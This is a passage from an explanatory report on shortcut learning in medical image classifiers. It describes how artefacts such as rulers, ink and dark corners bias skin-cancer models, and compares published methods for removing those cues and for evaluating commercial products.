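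### Photographing every lesion the same way

Clinics could require staff to photograph every lesion twice before anyone marks the skin, once without a ruler and once with one. The ruler's presence would then be unrelated to the doctor's suspicion, and the clinic would still have a record of the lesion's size. Putting a ruler in every photograph would also remove the association between rulers and suspicion, but the model would never be trained on a lesion without one and might respond unpredictably in clinics that don't use them.

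*Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) describes how ultrasound operators freeze the picture and then add text and calipers, the marks that show where a measurement begins and ends. Software could save the clean frame before the operator adds them.

A photography protocol needs the cooperation of every clinic, cannot change existing images, and cannot standardise everything. Pewton and colleagues explain that doctors can remove dark corners by zooming in, but a large lesion may then not fit in the frame. Larger lesions are more often malignant, so dark corners could still be more common in images of melanoma even if every clinic follows the protocol. Developers can check the protocol by counting artefacts by diagnosis in the new photographs and repeating the hidden-lesion test.

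### Collecting the missing combinations

Balancing the number of benign and malignant images does not remove the ruler cue. The invented collection in the first section already has 500 of each, but rulers appear in 40% of the malignant images and 10% of the benign ones. If the developer had reached that balance by randomly discarding 4,500 of 5,000 benign images, rulers would have appeared in about 10% of the benign images both before and after, so a ruler would still multiply the odds of malignancy by 4.

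The developer has to make rulers equally common in the two diagnoses. There are four simple ways to do this with the invented collection:

| Change | Images afterwards | Share with a ruler, both diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Add 250 benign images with a ruler | 1,250 | 40% |
| Add 1,500 malignant images without a ruler | 2,500 | 10% |
| Discard 375 benign images without a ruler | 625 | 40% |
| Discard 167 malignant images with a ruler | 833 | 10% |

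Adding images of benign lesions with rulers requires the least data collection, and the clinic can take them during its normal work. The new images should come from the same clinics and cameras as the malignant ones. If they all came from a student health service, the network could learn to classify that service's photographs as benign. The developer also has to count the other artefacts again afterwards, because a change that balances rulers between the two classes may unbalance ink markings.

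Public labels make it easier to find the missing combinations. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) reports dark edges in 9,187 of the 25,331 images in the 2019 ISIC dataset (36%), rulers in 3,445 (14%) and ink in 621 (2%). The paper's files keep the original image names, so developers can match the artefacts to the diagnoses and recalculate the correlation between rulers and melanoma, which was earlier estimated from far fewer annotated rulers. *DermArtifactDB* offers yes-or-no labels for seven kinds of artefact in public dermoscopy images. Automatic detectors made the labels, and experts then reviewed them.

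### Pooling hospitals with different disease rates

Researchers often add another hospital's images to obtain more cases, but if the disease rates differ, the hospital becomes a cue, as in the earlier pneumonia study. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives pneumonia rates of 6.8% for Boston's MIMIC-CXR X-rays and 1.3% for the NIH collection, so in the pooled data the odds of pneumonia are about 5.5 times as high for a Boston image. One network identified which of four collections an X-ray came from 73% of the time, even when given only the central 8 by 8 pixels, compared with 25% for guessing.

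Compton and colleagues trained networks for nine diagnostic labels, using images from one hospital or from that hospital plus a second. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded the lowest of the four results. Adding the second hospital reduced this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though half of the test groups came from that hospital. In 37 of the 47, accuracy rose in the groups whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from the hospital and fell in the others, as would happen if the networks used the hospital as a cue. Some of the losses may have occurred because adding mostly healthy patients makes a network less likely to report disease at a fixed cut-off.

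The researchers then discarded patients without the disease from the hospital with the lower rate until the two rates matched. This improved the result in 45 of the 47 comparisons, but the pooled network beat the one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of those. Equalising the rates worsened the result in 26 of the 61 comparisons where pooling hadn't hurt, probably because it discarded so much data. For pneumonia in the Boston and NIH collections, equalising would discard about 82% of the NIH images without pneumonia. Reweighting, covered in the next section, avoids discarding images.

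The hospital can still be a useful cue when pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals. Suppose that pneumonia makes part of an X-ray brighter and that one hospital's scanner makes every image brighter. A network that recognises the scanner can interpret the brightness better, but it may then misread images from a third scanner. Developers therefore still need an external test set and separate scores for each group.

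### Cropping and masking

Cropping cuts off the edges of an image, while masking blacks out everything outside the lesion's outline. Both can remove rulers and ink beside a lesion, but not hair or ink on top of it. Cropping helped in the earlier ink experiment.

*Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* (Maron, Hekler and colleagues, 2021) compared networks trained on full images with networks trained on masked ones. One program outlined the lesions and another classified them as moles or melanomas. The researchers trained each type of classifier five times and tested it on images prepared the same way as its training images. The table gives average balanced accuracy, which is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. The Portuguese and German images are two of the three parts of the external test set.

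| Training images | Held-out | All external | Portuguese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, full | 89.4% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 75.7% |
| HAM10000, masked | 87.6% | 69.9% | 84.4% | 71.1% |
| ISIC 2017, full | 80.0% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| ISIC 2017, masked | 77.1% | 78.2% | 86.4% | 68.7% |

Masking slightly reduced performance on the held-out images, but it greatly improved the external result for HAM10000 and hardly changed it for ISIC. Most of the improvement came from the Portuguese images, which usually have black corners. When the researchers cropped these corners off, the specificity of the HAM10000 networks trained on full images rose from 30.9% to 65.8%, while sensitivity fell by only two percentage points.

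The same cropping made the ISIC networks trained on full images miss more cancers. Their sensitivity fell from 82.0% to 67.5%, while their specificity rose from 85.4% to 89.4%. Maron and colleagues suspect that both groups of networks used black corners as a sign of melanoma, although cropping may also have distorted the images or removed parts of lesions. If they are right, cleaning images for a model trained on uncleaned ones can be dangerous, because it removes evidence the model used to recognise cancer. Developers should retrain the model on cleaned images and set its threshold again.

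Masking also makes the classifier depend on the program that draws the outlines. When the researchers replaced the program's outlines of the Portuguese lesions with a dermatologist's, the specificity of the masked ISIC networks fell from 82.4% to 63.2%. The networks had been trained on the program's outlines and were apparently sensitive to the difference, even though the dermatologist's outlines should have been better. A developer can check for this by shifting or widening the outlines slightly and counting the decisions that change.

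### Losing useful context

Maron and colleagues name sun damage, ageing and an increase in blood vessels in the surrounding skin as signs of higher risk. Masking removes all of these signs along with the rulers, so the small losses on held-out images could mean that the masked networks had lost a shortcut, useful context or both.

On the German images, balanced accuracy was lower with masking for both training collections, but the cause is hard to determine. Maron and colleagues suspect poor outlines. For the ISIC networks, however, the AUC rose from 0.814 to 0.880. The masked networks ranked the lesions better, so their lower balanced accuracy probably reflects an unsuitable threshold more than missing information. For the HAM10000 networks, the AUC also fell, from 0.857 to 0.825, which is compatible with lost context.

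A developer can train one model on images that keep a narrow ring of skin around each lesion and another on images that keep a wider ring, then test both on external images without visible artefacts. If the wider ring improves the results, the skin may contain useful information. A doctor could also record sun damage separately, so that the clinic can use it without giving the model the rest of the background.

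### When centred lesions create a new cue

Segmentation networks, which mark the pixels that belong to a lesion, can also learn shortcuts. Lin and colleagues demonstrated one in U-Net, a standard segmentation network. The cue came from how people had prepared the data and designed the network rather than from an object in the photograph.

U-Net classifies each pixel using the area around it. For a pixel near the border, part of this area lies outside the image, and the software fills that part with zeros, a step called zero padding. The zeros indicate that the pixel is near the border. In the ISIC 2017 dataset, lesions usually lie near the centre, so pixels near the border nearly always show healthy skin. The network can therefore learn to label them as healthy from their position alone.

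To test this, the researchers divided each image into quarters and kept one at random, so that many lesions touched the border. A network trained on the original images often failed to mark the parts of lesions near the border, and its accuracy fell with distance from the centre. A second network, trained on randomly chosen quarters, remained accurate across the whole image. Lin and colleagues recommend random cropping during training, which fewer than 15% of papers on skin-lesion segmentation since 2014 had used. Filling the padding with a reflection of the image would probably weaken the cue, but they expect some of it to remain.

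Random cropping is safe for segmentation because the software crops the correct outline together with the image. For diagnosis, a crop may leave out the lesion but keep the label "malignant", which would train the network to associate healthy skin with melanoma. Developers should check that each crop still contains the lesion.

### Erasing artefacts

Inpainting keeps the surrounding skin but requires knowing where every artefact is. Wegley and colleagues outlined the ink and dark edges by hand. For hair and rulers, they used a program and then corrected its output by hand. The filled area may also become a cue if it appears mostly in images of one diagnosis, which was a risk in the earlier experiment with coloured patches.

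Lin and colleagues trained another network to outline organs in 3,775 ultrasound images of pregnancies. Erasing the calipers and text from the test images reduced the overlap between its outlines and a doctor's from 77.0% to 70.9% for the fetal head and from 93.8% to 91.8% for the thigh bone. They then trained a network on inpainted images and tested it on recordings in which operators added marks to a frozen picture. For the cervix, the overlap between the network's outlines before and after marking was 97.0%, versus 82.4% for the original network. The unmarked frames were real, so the test didn't depend on inpainted images, but it measured only whether the outlines stayed the same, not whether they were correct.

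In their 2023 study of dark corners, *Friend or Foe?*, Pewton and colleagues trained an InceptionResNetV2 network on 5,512 images without dark corners and used 614 more to choose the best version. All 4,124 test images had dark corners, and half showed melanomas. The researchers tested the network on the original images and on versions inpainted with the Navier-Stokes and Telea methods, which extend the surrounding colours into the dark area. They also trained two networks on images with artificial dark corners, either hard-edged or blurred. The table gives sensitivity and specificity for each size of corner.

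| Corner size (test images) | No corners in training | Same network, Telea inpainting | Hard-edged corners in training | Blurred corners in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% of image (484) | 90% / 26% | 87% / 27% | 83% / 36% | 81% / 35% |
| Small (1,818) | 86% / 32% | 86% / 30% | 90% / 33% | 85% / 35% |
| Medium (976) | 91% / 24% | 88% / 30% | 94% / 31% | 75% / 53% |
| Large (846) | 99% / 1% | 72% / 50% | 96% / 13% | 39% / 80% |

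The first network classified almost every image with large corners as melanoma. Inpainting these images raised its AUC from 0.58 to 0.68, but inpainting did not help with small corners or those covering less than 1% of the image. For the network trained with blurred corners, inpainting medium corners lowered the AUC from 0.70 to 0.68 with Telea and 0.67 with Navier-Stokes.

Training with blurred corners raised accuracy on large corners from 51% to 60%, but the network then missed 61% of the melanomas. Combining training on hard-edged corners with Telea inpainting gave the best AUC for large corners, 0.71. That network found 65% of the melanomas and correctly classified 62% of the other lesions.

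The first network's training images had no dark corners, so it could not have learned to associate them with melanoma. It may have treated the black areas as dark pigment. The study therefore tests ways of handling an unfamiliar artefact, and is weaker evidence about removing a learned shortcut. Dark corners don't explain most of the poor performance either. The network's AUC was 0.88 on validation images but only 0.65 on test images whose corners covered less than 1% of the picture. The test images must have differed from the training images in other ways, which neither inpainting nor artificial corners would correct.

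### Adding artefacts to both diagnoses

Adding artefacts at random is meant to teach a network that the artefacts are irrelevant, but the simplest version does not fully remove an existing association. Suppose the developer selects half of the 1,000 invented photographs at random and pastes a ruler into any that lack one. Rulers now appear in 70% of malignant and 55% of benign images, so a ruler multiplies the odds of malignancy by about 1.3 instead of 4. The absence of a ruler still multiplies the odds by 30/45, or two thirds.

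Pasting rulers into 150 benign images would equalise the proportions with rulers at 40%, but three quarters of the benign rulers would be artificial and all the malignant ones real. A network that could tell the two kinds apart could still use real rulers as a sign of malignancy. It is safer to start with images without rulers, or erase the real ones, and then add the same designs at the same rate to benign and malignant images. Artificial artefacts can also lack details of real ones. When Pewton and colleagues increased the contrast of real dark corners, they found faint patterns, possibly from the dermoscope's lamps, that plain black corners would not reproduce.

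When Attia and Mukherjee repainted the skin around both melanomas and other lesions, the results on external images of dark skin barely changed. They also trained a version in which only melanomas received artificial backgrounds. It used 6,224 images of other lesions and 774 of melanomas, plus enough repainted copies of the melanomas to make the two groups equal in size. About 88% of the melanoma images therefore had artificial skin, while none of the others did.

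| Training images | Correct, 342 internal images | Correct, 100 external images |
|---|---|---|
| Original, unbalanced | 74.3% | 82% |
| Balanced with repainted melanomas | 79.5% | 63% |

The internal result improved while the external one became much worse. The network may have learned to associate artificial skin with melanoma, or memorised the repeated lesions. The external set is small, but a developer who looked only at the internal result would have chosen the model that performed worse on the external patients.

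A paired test after retraining should use artefacts made differently from those added in training, preferably real ones. Otherwise the network may pass because it has learned to ignore one kind of artificial artefact. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) applies this principle by using separate image generators for training and testing. It also compares the generated images with ordinary augmentation and with repeated originals, using the same number of training images so that a larger training set cannot explain an improvement.

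## Training a model not to rely on a known cue

Developers can also leave the images as they are and change the training procedure, so that relying on a ruler no longer lowers the loss. Most methods of this kind need labels that record which images contain the cue.

### Why ordinary training can sacrifice a small group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the training images:

average loss = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n,

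where ℓᵢ is the loss on image i and n is the number of images. Every photograph counts equally, so the 50 benign lesions with a ruler make up only 5% of the average in the invented collection of 1,000.

Two very simple models, neither of which can see the lesion, show what follows. One ignores the ruler and gives every photograph a 50% probability of malignancy. The other gives 80% if there is a ruler, since 200 of the 250 photographs with one are malignant, and 40% if there isn't. The loss on a photograph is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. (This is the loss from the first section, written in terms of probabilities.)

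| Group | Photographs | Loss, ruler ignored | Loss, ruler used | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | 200 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 1.25 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 300 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Benign, ruler | 50 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 5 |
| Benign, no ruler | 450 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Average over photographs | | 0.69 | 0.63 | |
| Average over groups | | 0.69 | 0.81 | |

Using the ruler lowers the average loss per photograph from 0.69 to 0.63, so ordinary training moves towards the model that uses it. The loss on benign lesions with a ruler more than doubles, but there are too few of them to change the outcome. A real network can also use the lesion's appearance, but the same trade-off arises when that appearance is ambiguous.

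### Giving each group the same weight

The simplest remedy is to multiply the loss on each photograph by the weight in the last column, which is 250 divided by the size of the photograph's group. Each group then counts as 250 photographs. With these weights, using the ruler raises the average loss from 0.69 to 0.81, so training no longer favours it. Oversampling, which shows the network the rare photographs more often, has the same effect on average. Either method can also equalise disease rates between hospitals without discarding images.

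The drawback of weighting is that 50 photographs count as 250. A wrong label on one of them counts nine times as much as a wrong label on a benign lesion without a ruler, and any feature they share by chance is weighted just as heavily. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 1,000² / 1,910, or about 524. For estimating an average, the weighted collection is therefore only about as informative as 524 equally weighted photographs.

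A large network can also memorise the 50 photographs. Its loss on them is then close to zero, so multiplying that loss by five has almost no effect. The network may still misclassify new benign lesions that have a ruler beside them.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

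minimise max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄),

where each L is the average loss in one group. In the table, the worst group's loss is 0.69 if the model ignores the ruler and 1.61 if it uses it, so this objective also favours ignoring it.

Delzer and Bender describe the training procedure that Sagawa and colleagues developed for Group DRO. Every step uses all the groups but gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. Unlike the fixed weights above, these weights depend on how hard a group is to diagnose as well as on its size. If benign lesions with rulers are hard to diagnose for some other reason, Group DRO will still give more weight to them and less to the other groups.

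To stop the network memorising the small groups, Sagawa and colleagues penalised large parameter values strongly and ended training early. They also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a number the developer chooses. This term is three times as large for the group of 50 as for the group of 450. The method requires cue and diagnosis labels for every training and validation image.

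Group DRO doesn't necessarily make accuracy equal across groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists the method's accuracy on CheXpert X-rays as 74.5% in the worst group and 78.9% on average.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, deep feature reweighting. The last layer of a network combines the values that the earlier layers have calculated from the image:

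score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ + b.

The developer first trains the whole network as usual, then freezes the earlier layers so that the h values for each image stay fixed, and retrains only the weights w and the constant b on a set with equal numbers of images from each group. The method assumes that the earlier layers have learned to recognise signs of melanoma, and that the network relies on the ruler only because the last layer gives it too much weight.

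Only this balanced set needs cue labels, apart from any images used to choose settings. But the rarest group limits its size. With 50 benign lesions that have a ruler, the set can contain at most 200 photographs. According to Delzer and Bender, the method works better with images that the network hasn't already trained on. If the developer sets aside a random fifth of the 1,000 photographs, the balanced set shrinks to about 40.

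Balancing only the diagnoses is not enough, because rulers would still be more common in the images of malignant lesions. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) tried last-layer retraining with class labels, which are equivalent to diagnoses, instead of group labels. On photographs of faces, the retrained network had high average accuracy but relied on the misleading features.

### Removing the cue from the network's internal values

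Adversarial removal adds a second classifier, which predicts from the network's internal values whether a ruler is present. The main network minimises

L = L(diagnosis) − λ × L(cue),

where λ sets the strength of the removal. The minus sign means that the main network's loss falls when the cue classifier does badly. Meanwhile, the cue classifier is trained to do as well as possible. The software does this by reversing the sign of the cue classifier's adjustments to the earlier layers, as in Brown and colleagues' experiments with age. The method needs a cue label for each training image.

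Removing all information about a cue from a network conflicts with diagnosis when the cue and the disease are linked. In the invented collection, 80% of the photographs with a ruler and 40% of those without one show a malignant lesion, so the correct diagnosis alone predicts the presence of a ruler with an AUC of 0.70. The network would have to discard information about the diagnosis to make rulers completely unpredictable. Giving the groups equal weight first removes this conflict, because the diagnosis then no longer predicts the ruler.

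### Penalising explanations that credit the cue

A developer who knows where the cue is in each image can penalise the network for using that area. Rieger, Singh and colleagues tested such a penalty in *Interpretations are useful*, the study that supplied the rough count of rulers. They minimised

prediction loss + λ × Σ |βᵢ|,

where βᵢ is the importance that an explanation method assigns to the unwanted area in image i. The method they used, contextual decomposition, splits the network's output into a part that comes from the chosen area and a remainder. It does so while the network processes the image, which takes less memory than penalising gradients.

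The cue was the coloured patches that Nauta and colleagues also studied, which appeared only in benign ISIC images. To locate the patches, a program divided each image into areas of similar colour and selected those that differed clearly from typical light skin. On dark skin, this rule could select the skin itself. The researchers then retrained the final layers of VGG16 and tested it on all the test images and separately on those without patches. The table gives averages over three training runs. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of "malignant" results that are correct.

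| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, patch images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The penalty raised the AUC on images without patches by 0.02, while simply leaving out the training images with patches raised it by half as much. The gradient penalty may have done poorly partly because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches of images and a low learning rate.

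No malignant lesion in either test set had a patch, so the tests could not show whether a patch would still make the network miss a cancer, which is the most dangerous error. Adding patches to malignant images, as Nauta and colleagues did with their own network, would be much more informative than a change of 0.02 in AUC.

Penalties of this kind seem to work best when the cue is separate from the object. Rieger and colleagues also used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner that indicated the digit, and the decomposition penalty raised accuracy from 60% to 97%. When the cue was the digit's own colour, and the colours were inverted in the test images, the penalty raised accuracy from 0.2% to only 31%. A ruler beside a mole is more like the grey square, while a camera's colour cast is more like the digit's colour.

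When a cue has no specific location in the image, a developer can penalise the network's sensitivity to a concept direction by adding λS² to the loss, where S is the sensitivity that TCAV calculates. This requires cue labels for a sample of images but no outlines. If the direction for "ruler" partly overlaps with the direction for "irregular border", the penalty will also make the network less sensitive to irregular borders, which are a sign of melanoma. Delzer and Bender therefore recommend calculating the direction from images that share a diagnosis.

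### Seven artefacts in skin images

Skin images usually contain several possible cues at once. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, recorded seven artefacts by hand in the ISIC and Atlas images from the 2019 hidden-lesion test: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. Each artefact was only modestly correlated with the diagnosis, but networks detected them easily, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.98 on ISIC images.

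To show whether a network relied on the artefacts, the researchers built "trap sets". They divided the ISIC images so that the artefacts were associated with one diagnosis in the training set and the opposite one in the test set. A network that relies on the artefacts therefore does badly on the test set.

They tried two remedies. One replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images. The other used an adversarial method, Learning Not to Learn, with a separate cue classifier for each artefact. The table gives AUCs for ResNet-18 trained on the trap set.

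| Method | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopy | Atlas, close-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Background replaced | 0.624 | 0.705 | not tested |
| Adversarial removal | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

The ordinary network's AUC of 0.447 means it ranked lesions slightly worse than guessing, as expected if it followed the artefacts. Adversarial removal raised the AUC only to about chance level, though it helped somewhat on the Atlas. Replacing the background did better on the trap test but slightly worse on the Atlas. In a larger network, adversarial removal gave an AUC of 0.701 on the close-ups, compared with 0.634 for ordinary training. These two results come from different network designs, however, so the method may not explain the difference.

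Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the artefacts were too entangled with the diagnosis for the adversarial method to separate them. They also tried using more training images, making the cue classifiers deeper and attaching them to a later layer, but none of these changes helped. Since no single artefact was strongly correlated with the diagnosis, they suspected that networks combine many weak cues or use differences between cameras that people cannot see and therefore cannot label. Replacing the background has the same limit as masking, because artefacts on top of the lesion remain.

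Two years later, the group had more success with Group DRO. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) used 12,360 training images from the 2019 ISIC collection, which other networks had labelled for artefacts. Seven artefacts and two diagnoses give 2⁷ × 2 = 256 possible groups, of which more than 90 contained training images. In the most extreme trap set, the correlation between rulers and melanoma was 0.35 in training and −0.34 in testing.

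| Method | AUC on the trap test |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.58 |
| Representation Self-Challenging, no cue labels | 0.59 |
| Group DRO | 0.68 |
| Ordinary training, test images cropped | Above 0.72 |
| Group DRO, test images cropped | 0.74 |

At each training step, Representation Self-Challenging blanks out the internal values that most influence the output, which forces the network to learn others as well. It made almost no difference here. For the cropped tests, the researchers enlarged each lesion to fill the frame and replaced its surroundings with random noise. Cropping helped the ordinary network more than Group DRO did, and once the images were cropped, Group DRO added at most 0.02. The ordinary network's improvement with cropping also supports the assumption behind last-layer retraining, since the network must have learned useful lesion features despite the misleading artefacts.

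When the researchers made the training set less biased, Group DRO did worse than ordinary training on the matching test set, as expected if the artefacts still helped there. The results on four outside collections were mixed. Group DRO alone helped on one collection at every level of bias and on another only when the training set was strongly biased. Adding the cropping helped consistently on only one collection, of smartphone photographs, and lowered performance on the other three. The collections that benefited most shared artefacts with the training images, such as dark corners or ink. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned to ignore a known set of artefacts but had not learned to rely on medically meaningful features.

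### Comparing the methods on other medical images

Müller and Berens (2026) provide the clearest recent comparison in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. In one experiment, networks detected fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, and the cue was the patient's sex. In another, they detected drusen (small deposits under the retina) in eye scans, and the cue was a faint pattern the researchers had added. The cue matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. It was unrelated to the diagnosis in the balanced test sets and pointed to the wrong diagnosis in 95% of the images in the reversed test sets.

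Besides oversampling and adversarial removal, they tested methods that split the network's internal values into two parts. One part, z₁, predicts the disease and the other, z₂, predicts the cue. Training minimises

L(disease and cue) + λ × D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. The table shows two such measures, distance correlation and mutual information, both of which are zero only when the parts are independent.

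| Method | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, reversed | Eye scans, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Oversampling | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial removal and oversampling | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and oversampling | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

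On the X-rays, oversampling alone did about as well as any other method. On the eye scans, adding distance correlation to oversampling raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98, though the results for oversampling alone varied widely between training runs. Distance correlation without oversampling hardly helped on the X-rays, probably because of the conflict described above, in which a network cannot easily separate sex from disease when the two almost always go together. The mutual-information method avoided this problem but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with two minutes for oversampling and three for distance correlation with oversampling.

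Oversampling left more information about sex in the part of the network that predicted disease than training with distance correlation did. A simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from that part with 67% accuracy after oversampling and 54% after distance correlation was added. The two methods had almost the same AUC on the reversed X-rays, so the remaining information did little to reduce performance on them.

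These results come from a severe test. Even the ordinary training of the comparison networks included predicting the cue, which may have made them more likely to use it. The methods generally helped less when the link between the cue and the class was weaker. When 85% or fewer of the images with the cue belonged to the matching class, none helped substantially on a third dataset, of handwritten digits, although several still helped on the X-rays. The comparable figure for rulers in the invented collection is 80%.

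### Methods that need few or no cue labels

Labelling every ruler takes time, and developers cannot label a cue they haven't noticed. Just Train Twice does not use such labels in training. It trains an ordinary network, then trains a second one with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. In the invented collection, these would include many benign lesions with rulers, but also unusual melanomas and photographs with wrong labels. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that Just Train Twice and several other methods that avoid group labels in training still use them in the validation set.

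Another approach, Spectral Relevance Analysis, sorts heat maps into clusters, and a person inspects the clusters to find which images share a cue. When Delzer and Bender used it to create group labels, it worked poorly for complex cues and very small groups.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation gave more consistent results than the other methods in a comparison on two face datasets, one artificial dataset and two medical datasets, which contained images of lymph-node tissue and ovarian follicles. An image generator alters each training image just enough to change the network's decision, and an expert or a reliable second model judges the result. If adding a ruler changes the decision from "benign" to "malignant", the expert still calls the lesion benign, and the altered image joins the training set with that label. This adds examples to rare groups, such as benign lesions with rulers, without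 anyone labelling rulers beforehand. Bender worked on both the comparison and the method, so an independent test would be valuable. The method also depends on the generator, which may change more than the cue.

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares its own method with two older ones, Group DRO and Just Train Twice, but uses their developers' recommended settings without adjusting them to the medical images. This could favour the new method, because those settings may not suit the images.

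### How validation can bring the shortcut back

All these methods have settings, such as λ, that the developer chooses by comparing results on validation images. If the validation images are a random sample of the same collection as the training images, the ruler predicts the diagnosis in them too. The following invented results are for a validation set of 200 photographs.

| Group | Weak penalty, correct | Strong penalty, correct |
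|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | 38 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 49 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Benign, ruler | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Benign, no ruler | 85 of 90 | 77 of 90 |
| All photographs | 88% | 85% |
| Average of the four groups | 78% | 84% |

A developer who chooses the penalty by overall accuracy will pick the weak one and largely restore the shortcut. Averaging the accuracy of the four groups leads to the better choice, but it requires cue labels, and with only ten benign photographs with a ruler, each one changes that group's accuracy by ten percentage points. In most of Delzer and Bender's experiments, the smallest group had only two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They found that choosing settings this way was unreliable.

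Bissoto and colleagues measured how much the choice of settings can matter. Their 2022 networks reached an AUC of 0.77 on the trap test when the researchers chose the settings using information from that test, higher than any result they obtained without it. A developer would not have that information about a future clinic. A practical alternative is to set aside extra photographs from the rare groups for validation, though this leaves fewer for training.

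### When one cue replaces another

A network that can no longer use rulers may start relying on ink if ink also lowers the loss. *Peel, Don't Whack* calls this the Whac-a-Mole effect, which Li and colleagues documented in 2023 on everyday images. Müller and Berens also warn that controlling one cue does not rule out others, and their experiments tested only one cue at a time.

Weighting can even create a cue. Suppose ink appears in 20% of the malignant photographs, whether or not they show a ruler, and in 20% of the benign ones, so it doesn't help predict the diagnosis. But among the benign photographs, ink appears in 20 of the 50 with a ruler and 80 of the 450 without one. With weights of 5 and 0.56, these count as 100 and 44 photographs, so ink now appears in 29% of the weighted benign photographs and still in 20% of the malignant ones. The network could learn that ink means "benign" and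 miss melanomas that a surgeon has marked for removal.

The developer can detect this by repeating the artefact counts with the weights applied. Balancing rulers and ink together would require eight groups, the smallest with only 20 photographs. Each further cue doubles the number of groups, so a developer with a small collection cannot balance every cue. After retraining, the developer should run paired tests for rulers, ink and the other suspected cues.

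## Judging the evidence for a skin-cancer product

A hospital that buys a skin-cancer classifier usually cannot retrain it or inspect its training images, so it has to rely on the developer's documents, published studies and its own checks of the finished product. Errors are more dangerous when no doctor looks at the lesion afterwards. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a classifier called DERM has gone live across 18 hospital trusts in England, where it discharges patients with harmless lesions without involving a dermatologist.

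### Questions for the developer

| Question | What an adequate answer contains |
|---|---|
| Where did the images come from? | The hospitals, dates and cameras for the training and test images, the number of malignant and benign cases from each, how doctors reached the diagnoses, and whether any test hospital also supplied training images |
| Whose lesions did staff photograph, and why? | The type of clinic, how patients came to it, who chose the lesions, what share were malignant, and the patients' ages and skin types |
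| Which artefacts did the developer test? | A paired test of each artefact the buyer's clinic uses, with the number of decisions that changed in each direction at the product's threshold |
| Are there separate results for each group? | Sensitivity and specificity with and without each suspected cue, and by skin type, age and camera, with case numbers and confidence intervals |
| Were the test cases consecutive patients? | The number of patients referred, the number excluded and why, and how researchers diagnosed lesions that nobody biopsied |
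| Which images do the instructions allow? | Approved cameras and lenses, excluded lesions and body sites, rules about rulers and ink, and what the software does with an unsuitable image |

Published studies often lack tests on images from another source or pathology results for every cancer. In their 2021 review, Daneshjou and colleagues found that only 14 of 57 studies presenting a new skin-image model had tested it on images from another source. Of the 56 studies that included skin cancer, 36 had confirmed every cancer by pathology.

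The patients in a study may differ from those who will use the product. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* describes a Dutch trial that invited about 226,000 insured adults, of whom just over 19,000 agreed to take part. During the trial, 6.7% of participants had a diagnosis of skin cancer or a precancerous lesion, compared with 2.4% of people who did not respond. Studies may also exclude some groups. FindATrial's *AI decision support for detecting skin cancer in primary care* lists a trial that excludes people with skin types V and VI, so its results will not show how well the tool works for them.

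A buyer without access to the model's parameters can still check whether artefacts affect its results by photographing the same harmless moles with and without the clinic's own ruler and comparing the model's outputs. Approved products still need this check, because ink and some scale bars greatly increased the false alarms of approved classifiers in the tests described earlier.

Researchers may enrol consecutive patients but still select which of the patients' lesions to study. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies that collected their data prospectively, meaning as patients came in. All 11 enrolled consecutive patients, but nine included only lesions that were pigmented or suspected of being melanoma. The reviewers think this probably made sensitivity look too high and specificity too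 low, because the studies left out many of the easy benign lesions seen in ordinary practice.

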